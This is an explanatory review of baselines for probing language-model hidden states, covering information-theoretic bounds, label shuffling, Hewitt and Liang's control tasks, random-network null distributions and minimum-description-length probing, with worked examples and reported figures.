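# Counterfactual and null baselines for measuring concept information in language models

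## What it means to measure a concept in a hidden state

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Many researchers look for familiar properties in these numbers, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, or whether a review is favourable. The result is usually a score. For example, a small classifier trained on the hidden states might recover the property in nine texts out of ten. Whether that score amounts to a discovery depends on what the same procedure would have given if there had been nothing to discover. A baseline provides this comparison, either as a single value or, when researchers repeat the procedure many times, as a distribution of values. Researchers build baselines in several ways, which differ in how they define "nothing to discover".

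### From a text to a prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and each layer mixes information between positions. In a decoder-only model, the design of GPT-2 and Llama 2, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The hidden state at position t therefore depends only on the first t tokens, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) sets out. Write h for the hidden state of one text at a given layer, and H for the same thing as a random variable, when the text is a random draw. To predict the next word, the model takes h from the last layer, multiplies it with a stored vector e for each vocabulary item, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

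p(x | text) = exp(eₓ · h) / Σᵥ exp(eᵥ · h)

In the standard case, the hidden state h is a deterministic function of the text, so the same text always gives the same vector.

After the text "The kids", a competent English model gives "walk" a higher probability than "walks". *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this pair to illustrate verbal number, the property that separates singular from plural verbs. The paper cites earlier tests in which models had to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence and almost always chose correctly. These tests show that the models' predictions reflect number, but they don't show how the hidden state h encodes it.

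In this literature, a concept is a property with a small set of values. Guerner and colleagues give verbal number three values: singular, plural, and not applicable (for a word like "consternation"). Researchers usually assign values by labeling texts, by hand or with a parser, but they can also define the concept through lists of possible next words. For verbal number, Guerner and colleagues ran a tagger over English Wikipedia, collected third-person present verbs, and aligned them in pairs such as walks/walk. For opinions about restaurants, they had ChatGPT write lists of positive and negative adjectives, which do not form pairs. Word lists tie the concept to the model's own predictions but ignore context. For example, "walked" can go with a singular or a plural subject, so its number cannot be determined from a list.

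### Training and testing a probe

A probe is a classifier that predicts the concept from h while the language model stays fixed. The linear version, in the form given by *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, is

ĉ = g(Wh + b)

where W and b are the only numbers that training adjusts. With two values this comes down to a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, squashed into a probability of "plural". The researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, stores the hidden states, and adjusts W and b until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The test uses separate sentences, as in the formal set-up of *Conditional probing* (2021), because a probe with enough parameters can fit almost any labels on the data it has already seen.

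A probe's result is an accuracy or a cross-entropy, which is the average surprise at the correct labels. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that this number depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model and its training data. People tend to report it as a fact about the model alone.

### Information in bits

Accuracy is a crude unit, and information theory offers a finer one. The entropy of a concept is the average uncertainty about its value. Its usual symbol is H, which already stands for the hidden state, so the formulas below write Ent:

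Ent(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

If singular and plural are equally common, the entropy is 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which the hidden state reduces it:

I(C; H) = Ent(C) − Ent(C | H)

Suppose hidden states fall into two equally large clusters. In one cluster, 90% of the texts require a plural verb, and in the other, 90% require a singular one. The verb's number has 1 bit of uncertainty overall. Knowing the cluster reduces this to 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47 bits, so I(C; H) ≈ 0.53 bits. A probe that guesses the majority value of each cluster is right 90% of the time, even though the clusters provide only slightly more than half of the information needed to determine the verb's number.

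Conditional mutual information measures what the hidden state adds to something already known, Z:

I(C; H | Z) = Ent(C | Z) − Ent(C | H, Z)

Let Z be the number of the noun closest to the verb. Suppose this noun agrees with the verb in 90% of sentences and disagrees in the rest ("The keys to the cabinet are"), and that the two clusters reflect only Z. Knowing Z leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the verb's number, and the clusters remove none of it, so the conditional mutual information is zero even though I(C; H) is 0.53 bits. If the hidden state determined the verb's number exactly, the conditional mutual information would be 0.47 bits.

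Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of coordinates and do not come in two clusters, so nobody can read the true probabilities p(c | h) off a table. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed what a probe contributes here. Its cross-entropy exceeds the true conditional entropy by the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, and a divergence is never negative. Hence

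I(C; H) ≥ Ent(C) − cross-entropy of the probe

and a probe yields a lower bound, apart from sampling error. They applied this to parts of speech in English, using BERT, an older model that draws on the words both before and after a position. The 16 tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe, the best of 50 on validation data, left 0.23 bits, so BERT's hidden states carry roughly 3.4 bits about the tag. A better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always take the strongest probe they can train, against the usual advice to keep probes simple.

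### Why the text already contains everything

The same paper draws a much less comfortable consequence from the fact that h is a deterministic function of the text. Call the text X. Whoever has X can compute H, so H adds nothing to X, and Ent(C | X, H) = Ent(C | X). Extra knowledge can never increase uncertainty on average, so Ent(C | X, H) ≤ Ent(C | H). Put together:

I(C; H) ≤ I(C; X)

The data-processing inequality implies that no layer of any language model holds more Shannon information about verbal number than the input text does. If distinct texts always produce distinct hidden states, the hidden state holds exactly as much of this information as the text.

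Pimentel and colleagues assumed, as a mild condition, that different inputs produce different hidden states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in decoder-only models with smooth components, two different prompts end in different last-token states with probability one over the random starting weights, and that any finite number of training steps preserves this. They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without a mistake from the hidden states at every position of one GPT-2 layer. A prompt can in principle be recovered from its last-token state alone, but they offer no efficient method for doing so.

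The theorem also applies to an untrained network. An untrained model, a trained model and the raw text therefore all carry the same Shannon information about the concept, so we cannot use I(C; H) to distinguish them. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and argue that we learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the representation.

What distinguishes hidden states is how much work it takes to get the concept out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built this into the definition. Fix a class V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes, with the technical condition that a predictor may ignore its input. Let Ent_V(C | H) be the lowest average surprise that any member of V can reach when it has the hidden state, and Ent_V(C) the lowest it can reach without. Usable information, or V-information,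 is the difference:

I_V(H → C) = Ent_V(C) − Ent_V(C | H)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a narrower V, the two can differ greatly. For example, if a hidden state has two coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the concept is "plural" exactly when the signs agree, the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe gets 0 usable bits, while a probe with one hidden layer can get the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same gap for any label that a representation encodes in a strongly nonlinear way.

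Computation can also increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text, although a reader who cannot decrypt it can use almost none of that information. Decrypting the message increases the usable amount. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

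Hewitt illustrates this in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* with imaginary boxes that take in hard logic puzzles. One box prints the solution in a code of two nonsense words, and another prints a unique serial number for each puzzle. Both outputs preserve the Shannon information in the puzzle, but only the coded solution is useful. Hewitt concludes that mutual information is the wrong foundation for probing. That seems right for any claim about what a network has achieved, since injectivity makes every hidden state at least as informative as a serial number. But replacing mutual information with usable information makes every result relative to a choice of V, and no choice is neutral.

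### Why a single accuracy means little

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether this is high or low. Suppose the score is the probe's percentage accuracy at predicting whether a verb is singular or plural. If 85% of the test sentences have singular verbs, always answering "singular" comes within three points of the probe. Even if the classes are balanced, a probe on an untrained network with the same architecture might reach 80%, and a probe given only the word, without its context, might reach 87%. These baseline figures are invented, but each would change what we could conclude from the probe's score.

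The baselines in use differ in which part of the measurement they change.

| What changes | How | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Random labels for word types replace the real ones (control tasks) | Could the probe have reached its score by memorising? |
| Network | Random weights replace the trained ones | How much of the score depends on training? |
| Comparison representation | The probe gets something simpler, such as a context-free word vector | What does the hidden state add? |
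| Input text | Writers or programs alter the concept and try to keep the rest of the text | Does the result follow the concept or something that accompanies it? |
| Pairing of hidden-state components | The part of h that carries the concept joins the remainder of a different h | How much information does each part carry once the two are independent? |

Repeating a measurement many times with random labels or random networks produces a null distribution, which is the spread of results when the information or mechanism being tested is absent by construction. Edited texts and re-paired components approximate a counterfactual distribution, in which the concept varies independently of features that accompany it in ordinary data. A simpler representation gives a reference score, and the result is the difference between the hidden state's score and that reference.

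### Decoding, computing, using

Three claims run together in the literature, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the concept from the hidden state. Above-chance accuracy on new sentences supports this claim. Failure is harder to interpret, because the probe may be too limited.

The claim that a model computed a concept is stronger than the claim that the concept can be decoded from its hidden state. It requires the network to have contributed to making the concept decodable. Hewitt's criterion is that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". Decoding alone doesn't show this, because the probe may have learned the task from its own training labels or may use information that was already in the input. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) includes the first possibility among the alternative explanations that should be ruled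 out. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example of the second, a probe for grammatical category that relies on word identity because particular words mostly belong to particular categories.

A model uses a concept when the information in h contributes to what the model does. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a philosophical account by Harding in which an activation pattern counts as a representation only if the model uses its information in this way. There is fairly direct evidence against inferring use from a probe's accuracy. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on pairs in which every main-clause subject was singular, so subject number could not help with the task. A probe still recovered subject number from one of these encoders with 78.8% accuracy,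 against 79.5% for an encoder trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues instead started an encoder of the same type from random word vectors and trained it on the full dataset, probe accuracy for subject number fell from 76.5% to 67.7%, still well above chance.

These were small recurrent networks, but a recent experiment supports the same conclusion. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activations into many separate features and ranks them twice, by their weight in a probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. The two rankings overlap only weakly. Deleting features that rank high on both flips the output substantially more often than deleting the same number that rank high only for the probe. So probes pick up some of what drives the model's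 behaviour and much that does not, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show how much of each it uses.

Hewitt does not regard this as an objection to probing. People who adapt networks to new tasks or build their internal states into other systems need to know what they can extract, whether or not the original predictions depend on it. Someone who wants to know why the model gave "walk" a higher probability than "walks" has to intervene on the hidden state and see whether the prediction changes.

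## Baselines that randomise the labels

The simplest way to find out what a probe would score if the hidden states carried no information about the concept is to permute the labels at random. We keep every hidden state, so the hidden state of "The keys to the cabinet" may now carry the label "singular". We then train a new probe of the same kind and test it on held-out sentences, whose labels have also been permuted. Each label is as frequent as before, but the labels are now independent of H, so I(C; H) is zero and no probe can beat always guessing the most common label, except by luck. Repeating this with many permutations gives the null distribution of the probe's score.

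In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict properties such as subject number from the hidden states of Pythia, a family of open language models. With shuffled labels, the probes stayed below 56% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Their smallest set has 320 prompts, and the share of heads in 320 coin flips has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so an unusual shuffle of that set could score about 56% by chance. The shuffled run must repeat every choice the researcher made. For example, if the reported score comes from the best of 24 layers, the shuffled score must also come from the best layer in its own run.

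Beating shuffled labels is easy, though. Suppose a probe can tell from the hidden state that the current word is "walks", and has memorised that "walks" was labelled "singular" in training. With the real labels, the memorised label is also correct in new sentences. After shuffling, different occurrences of "walks" have different labels, so the probe's accuracy falls to chance however much it can memorise. The comparison therefore counts everything the probe memorised as information in the hidden state.

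### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, moved the randomness from the single example to the word type. A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and each place where it occurs in the corpus is a token of that type. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, their procedure runs as follows:

1. For each word type v, draw a random tag r(v), independently of all other types. The draws follow the tag frequencies of the corpus, so that common tags stay common.
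2. Relabel the corpus. Every occurrence of v gets the tag r(v), whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe with the same design and settings on the new labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out sentences and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

Grammar does not help predict the tag r(v). The probe has to identify the word from h and map it to the tag learned in training, so it can do no better than chance on words that never occurred in training. If 95% of the test tokens belong to types from the training data and chance accuracy on the rest is 10%, the ceiling on accuracy is 95.5%.

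They built a second control task for dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word on which each word grammatically depends ("the" depends on "keys" in "the keys"). The answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences differ in length, so a fixed random position for each word type might not exist in a shorter sentence. They therefore randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, which set the answer to the word itself, the first word in the sentence, or the last word.

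The model was ELMo, an older design with two recurrent layers on top of word vectors, and the probes read its first layer. Training used the 39,832 training sentences of the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer ones that had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. For dependency edges, the counterpart of the linear probe is a bilinear one, which scores a pair of positions by a weighted sum of products of their coordinates. With default settings they got these percentages (rounding accounts for an odd tenth):

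| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

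The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on real parts of speech but differ by more than 20 points on random tags, because the multilayer probes can memorise almost all of the arbitrary word-tag pairs. Hidden layers improve accuracy somewhat on dependency edges, but the probe with one hidden layer learned the random rules slightly better than English syntax.

Most of that capacity was unnecessary. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer probe still tagged 97.2% of tokens correctly on the real task, while its accuracy on the control task fell to 80.6%. Dropout, the usual remedy, switches off random coordinates during training. It slightly lowered the selectivity of the multilayer tagging probes but raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7, more than twice the 7.9 achieved with the paper's hand-picked setting.

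The control accuracy of 71.2% shows how much the linear probe can memorise when memorising is the only way to predict the labels. It doesn't show how much of the probe's 97.2% accuracy on real tags came from memorising, because a probe trained on real tags may find a general grammatical feature in h and memorise very little. Low selectivity, meaning a small difference between the two accuracies, therefore can't tell us whether the real accuracy came from memorising or from such a feature.

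Hewitt and Liang looked for more direct evidence in the errors of ten linear probes and ten probes with one hidden layer. The multilayer probes often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the treebank labels as singular. The linear probes did this much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the multilayer probes may combine separate signs of plurality and of being a name into a distinction that the network itself does not represent, but they did not test this.

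### Should a baseline penalise memory?

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs controls, but they object to control tasks, which give each word a single fixed tag. In real language, "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, so its tag depends on context. A control task removes this ambiguity, and because its tags are also random, it hardly resembles language. A lookup table with no trained parameters can solve it as well as any method can, by returning the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is unknown. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at lookup. Pimentel and colleagues ask why anyone should want that, given that people also learn words by memorising them.

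They also draw the opposite lesson from "Systems". They argue that if a probe misreads the network, one should train a better probe, and that the multilayer probe was more accurate. But its advantage was only a tenth of a point. The two kinds of probe made about the same number of mistakes, though not the same ones, so overall accuracy is weak evidence of which one reflects ELMo more faithfully.

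The objection seems right when selectivity is used to choose a probe for estimating I(C; H), because any route from h to the tag is then legitimate, including a memorised dictionary. It is weaker when the claim is that the network computed the part of speech, because a probe that recognises the word and looks up its tag has done the last step itself. The control score is useful in that case because it measures how well the probe could do that step. Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, the control function, keeps the original labels and simplifies the representation.

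Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two camps with algebra. They used cross-entropy in place of accuracy. Write CE for the probe's cross-entropy on the real labels and D for the average divergence between its probabilities and the true ones. Let C′, CE′ and D′ be the control labels and the same two quantities for them. Then

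CE = Ent(C) − I(C; H) + D

CE′ = Ent(C′) − I(C′; H) + D′

and subtracting gives

CE′ − CE = I(C; H) − (D − D′) + [Ent(C′) − Ent(C)] − I(C′; H)

If the control labels have the same frequencies as the real ones, the term in square brackets is zero. Zhu and Rudzicz also assume that the control labels are independent of the hidden state, which removes the last term. This leaves the mutual information minus an error, D − D′. The error is small when the probe misses the true probabilities by about the same amount on both tasks, even if it misses them badly on both. Nobody can check this, because computing either divergence requires the true probabilities.

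They also read the first equation as support for the original worry, because either a large I(C; H) or a small D can produce a low cross-entropy, and they equate a small D with the probe learning the task. That is correct, but the point is limited, because by the lower bound of Pimentel and colleagues a probe can't extract more information than the hidden state contains, however much it learns.

The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because it fails for the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang. A word's random tag is independent of the hidden state only before the tags are drawn. The researcher draws them once and trains the probe on the result, so the tag becomes a function of the word, which the hidden state reveals. No probe could have predicted 92.8% of the control labels if they had been independent of its input. If the hidden state identifies the word exactly, I(C′; H) equals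 Ent(C′), CE′ reduces to D′, and the gap becomes D′ − CE, where D′ measures how badly the probe learned the random tags and CE is its cross-entropy on the real task. With a perfect probe, the gap would be zero or negative, however much information about grammar the hidden state holds.

The derivation fits plain shuffling, where independence holds. A probe that does not overfit then learns only the label frequencies, so D′ is close to zero and the gap is Ent(C) − CE. Researchers can compute this lower bound on mutual information without shuffling the labels.

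Zhu and Rudzicz then trained part-of-speech probes on a multilingual version of BERT, using over 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked them by selectivity and by the criterion of Pimentel and colleagues. They report high agreement between the two rankings, with rank correlations of 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). They call this high because a single criterion correlates no better with itself when measured once in accuracy and once in cross-entropy (0.06 to 0.18). It seems more natural to conclude that neither criterion gives a stable ranking of probes.

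### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks as tasks that "can only be learned by the probe itself", but their comparison of ELMo's layers conflicts with this description. The linear probe tagged 97.2% of tokens correctly from the first layer and 96.6% from the second, with selectivities (tagging accuracy minus control accuracy) of 26.0 and 31.4. Control accuracy was therefore about 71% on the first layer and 65% on the second. Both layers were tested with the same kind of probe, so the difference must come from ELMo. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that this may also explain the first layer's small lead on real tags. If so, the lead is not evidence that the first layer represents grammar better.

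Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) encountered the same dependence in *Probing via Prompting*, which aimed to do without a separate probe. Their method gives GPT-2 a sentence, repeats the word to be tagged, and has GPT-2 predict the tag as the next token. GPT-2's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a prefix of 200 artificial token vectors before the text. They compared this method with a multilayer probe and a linear probe (logistic regression), on both trained GPT-2 and a copy with all parameters reset to random values.

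| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: control tags | Random: real tags | Random: control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained network, with 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8. On the random network, however, it barely beats always answering with the most common tag, which gets 12.58% of real tags and 6.58% of control tags right, so a prefix evidently can't learn either task by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe, because it fell for every method when they randomised the network. Prompting's high control score may be partly due to the form of the prompt, which puts the word right before the answer,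 since a trained GPT-2 is good at using a word it has just read.

Control accuracy doesn't always fall on a random network. Hewitt and Liang found a control accuracy of about 76% on an untrained recurrent network, slightly higher than on ELMo's layers. However, their untrained network received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, whereas Li and colleagues reset everything. In both cases, the control score followed how easily a probe can recover the word from the hidden state. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on one fixed layer. Between layers or networks, a difference in selectivity may reflect only how they encode words, not the concept.

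### Restricting which labels may trade places

Shuffling labels only within groups of sentences that share a property controls for that property. In the earlier example, the two clusters reflect only the number of the noun nearest the verb, which agrees with the verb in 90% of sentences. A probe for verb number therefore scores 90%. Shuffling the labels across all sentences lowers the score to 50%, and the 40-point difference looks like evidence of subject–verb agreement. The difference disappears if the verb labels are shuffled separately among sentences with a singular nearest noun and those with a plural one. In the plural group, 90% of the labels are still "plural" after shuffling, so a probe that uses only the noun's number still scores 90%.

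Both shuffles are correct, but they test different null hypotheses. Free shuffling tests whether I(C; H) is zero. Shuffling within groups that share a value of Z tests whether I(C; H | Z) is zero, meaning that the hidden state H adds no information about C beyond what Z provides. Any dependence that a shuffle preserves also raises the baseline, so a researcher can't mistake it for the effect. A control task tests neither hypothesis, because it replaces the labels' dependence on the word with a different one and never makes the labels independent of H.

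In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) used a restricted shuffle for small networks that track a changing state, where every position in a sequence has its own label. The label is the number of brackets open at that point (0 to 10) in one task, the running parity of a string of zeros and ones in another, and the running product of permutations of three objects (six possible values) in the third. Jiang moved whole label sequences from one input to another, keeping each label at its original position. This preserves the order of labels within a sequence and their frequencies at each position, and breaks only the connection between the labels and the particular input.

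On bracket depth, probes trained on the shuffled sequences scored about 24.2%, the same as guessing from position alone, while guessing evenly among the 11 depths would be right 9.1% of the time. Position helps because the first bracket has to open and each later bracket changes the depth by one, so depth is always odd at odd positions and even at even positions. On the permutation task, the shuffled score was about 17.7%, against 16.7% for even guessing, because only two of the six products are possible after one step. Parity has no such regularity, and its shuffled score stayed at 50%. The real probes at the best layers scored between 94% and 100%, so the stricter baseline did not change the conclusion here. It would have mattered a great deal if the real score on bracket depth had been 30%, which is more than three times the even-guessing rate but only about 6 points above the shuffled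 score.

He and colleagues applied the idea to word categories. They trained linear probes to tell members from non-members for 35 categories from the dictionary database WordNet, such as nouns for animals. The probes read the stored vocabulary vectors e of the smallest Pythia model in the study (160 million parameters) rather than its hidden states. Words in a category may also be more frequent or shorter than other words, and a vector can reflect frequency without reflecting meaning. So He and colleagues put the tokens into bins by frequency, length, vector norm, spacing and token class, and shuffled the category labels only within bins. They also trained probes on random sets of tokens matched to the real categories, and on the token properties alone.

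The median accuracy over the 35 categories rose from 49.9% before training to 87.4% at the end. Accuracy was averaged over members and non-members, so guessing gives 50%. By step 512 of 143,000, 33 categories had passed the 95th percentile of both the within-bin shuffles and the matched random sets, and by step 1,000 all 35 had. The properties alone predicted some categories well early on, which free shuffling would not have revealed. The strictness of the within-bin test depends on the width of the bins. Frequency still varies within wide bins and can still help the real probe, while very narrow bins leave hardly any labels to exchange.

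Even a well-matched shuffle can fail to account for an artefact if shuffling removes it. For example, "Dog" and "dog" are separate tokens with similar vectors and the same category. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the real probe can classify the test token easily. Shuffling can give the two tokens different labels, so the null distribution doesn't fully reflect this advantage. To prevent this, He and colleagues kept variants of a word on the same side of the split, and the final median fell from 87.4% to 84.1%.

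## Baselines that replace the trained network

Shuffled labels and control tasks leave the language model unchanged. They can show that a probe found information in the hidden states, but an untrained network with the same architecture might have provided the same information. To check this, researchers replace the trained weights with random ones and repeat the measurement with the same texts, labels and probe. Probes on the random network often score far above chance.

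### Why random weights let information through

Suppose a network gives each vocabulary item a random vector e of length 1 with 768 coordinates (the number in the smaller version of BERT), and represents a review by the average of its word vectors. Two random vectors of this size are almost perpendicular. Their product is typically around 1/√768 ≈ 0.04, while the product of a vector with itself is 1. Now let aᵥ be +1 for each of 25 favourable words and −1 for each of 25 unfavourable ones, and give a linear probe the weights

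w = Σᵥ aᵥeᵥ

For any word on the list, w · eᵥ equals aᵥ plus an error of about 0.25 from the other 49 words. The probe's score for a review therefore roughly follows the balance of favourable and unfavourable words. The random vectors only distinguish the words from one another, and the probe learns which words matter from its training labels.

Random layers on top of the word vectors don't necessarily destroy the information in them. In BERT and GPT-2, each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the original word vector stays in the sum. The layers also mix in vectors from other positions, which gives the probe some context. For recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) cites the suggestion that an untrained network's dynamics and the regularities of the input together produce non-random activations. Engineers have long used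 this in reservoir computing, where they send a signal through a fixed random network and train only the model that reads its output.

Probes on random networks can score high. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which linear probes on random recurrent encoders scored up to 80.7% on the sentiment of film reviews. The paper's own runs with random GPT-2 networks averaged 57.8% and peaked at 76%. Because scores vary this much, a researcher who compares the trained model with only one random network may by chance get a baseline that is easy or hard to beat.

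Zhang (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that frozen random recurrent networks did strikingly well on syntactic probing tasks, but not when the probe had less training data. This fits the word-vector example, because a probe that has to learn the meaning of each random vector separately needs to see most of the words during training.

### A test with many random networks

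Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The standard statistics of the time produced the finding. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar artefacts, and propose a test against random networks. For a probe it works as follows:

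1. Choose a statistic T, such as accuracy on held-out texts, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Draw B networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Run the whole method on each of them, including the training of a new probe, and record the B null results.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.04. The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the trained network itself. Under the null hypothesis, the trained network is another draw from the same distribution as the random ones, so with B random networks its result is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. It comes first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give (1/21 ≈ 0.048 for B = 20 and 1/101 ≈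 0.0099 for B = 100).

Twenty random networks are therefore just enough for a single test at the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers separately, with the threshold divided by 12, would take at least 239. A researcher can use fewer networks by taking the best layer's score as the test statistic and choosing the best layer anew in each random network, as in each shuffled run. Neither approach requires retraining the language model.

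Even with full reinitialisation, a significance threshold of 0.05 allows false positives in up to one in twenty tests where there is no real effect. Méloux and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that "no dead salmon artifacts can remain".

### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 randomly reinitialised networks for each. In the first, they averaged BERT's token vectors at each layer and trained a linear probe to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews, using tenfold cross-validation on 1,000 sentences from the IMDb dataset. Every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks at a threshold of 0.05. At each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as BERT. BERT's advantage over the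 random networks did grow in the later layers.

This result is surprising because Zhang's finding suggests that random networks should do worse than trained ones when the probe has few training examples. One possible explanation is that, even on the trained network, a probe with 768 weights and only 900 training sentences can fit chance patterns in those sentences, which would hide some of BERT's advantage.

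The part-of-speech experiment used logistic regression probes on single token vectors from 500 sentences of a news corpus. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier work, and only these layers scored significantly higher than the random networks. They also beat the random networks by much less than they beat a baseline that always gives the most common tag.

Li and colleagues found a much larger difference for GPT-2, where resetting all parameters cut a linear probe's accuracy by more than half. The models and datasets differ, but how the weights are redrawn may also matter. Random layers that add small vectors to the word vector leave it almost intact, whereas adding large vectors obscures it. The scale of the random weights can therefore make the baseline easy or hard to beat.

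The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m represents where places are. Méloux and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each place name and trained a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to predict latitude and longitude. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the regression explains. This time they kept the trained embeddings (the stored word vectors) and randomised only the weights of the transformer blocks, the layers above the embeddings.

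The embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, presumably because pieces of names such as "ville" or "San" are more common in some parts of the world. Adding random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers their advantage was about 25 standard deviations of the null distribution. That figure is so large partly because the random networks differ little from one another. With 100 random networks, the p-value would have been 0.0099 whenever the trained network beat all of them, regardless of the margin.

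Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond the geometry in its embeddings. To support that conclusion, the trained layers must outperform the embeddings as well as the random blocks. Blocks that passed the embeddings on unchanged would keep an R² of 0.45, above the random blocks' 0.38, without having computed anything.

### Why a failed test does not show that information is absent

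Suppose that the current word always determines the concept, and that a probe reaches 100% on the trained network and on all 100 random ones. Then p = 101/101 = 1, even though the trained hidden states determine the concept completely. The random networks score just as well because they contain the information too, and the test is about how much training adds to the score. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about BERT's remaining layers. A failed test does not mean that a layer lacks information about parts of speech, because much of that information is linearly available in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

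A real gain over the baseline can be hard to see if the baseline already scores near the maximum. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained embeddings but had random matrices in all layers above. Besides accuracy, they measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states.

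In their online code, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any model. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on these labels, use its probabilities to encode the next portion, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in steps up to 100%. With K possible labels, t₁ labels in the first portion and pᵢ for the probe after portion i, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in portion i + 1)

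A short code requires a probe that predicts well after few examples. For ELMo's first layer above the embeddings, they found:

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, trained | Kilobits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 |
| Phrase types | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Dependency labels | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 |
| Named entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 |

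On parts of speech, the random layers lower accuracy by only 2.1 points but make the code 53% longer. The gap in accuracy is larger than it looks, because the error rate almost doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%. The code length also includes the probe's early mistakes, which final accuracy ignores, and according to Zhang, the random networks are weakest when there is little training data.

The random layers are still useful, because even random mixing of neighbouring words provides context. With the embeddings alone, the probe reached 91.3% on parts of speech and the code took 462 kilobits.

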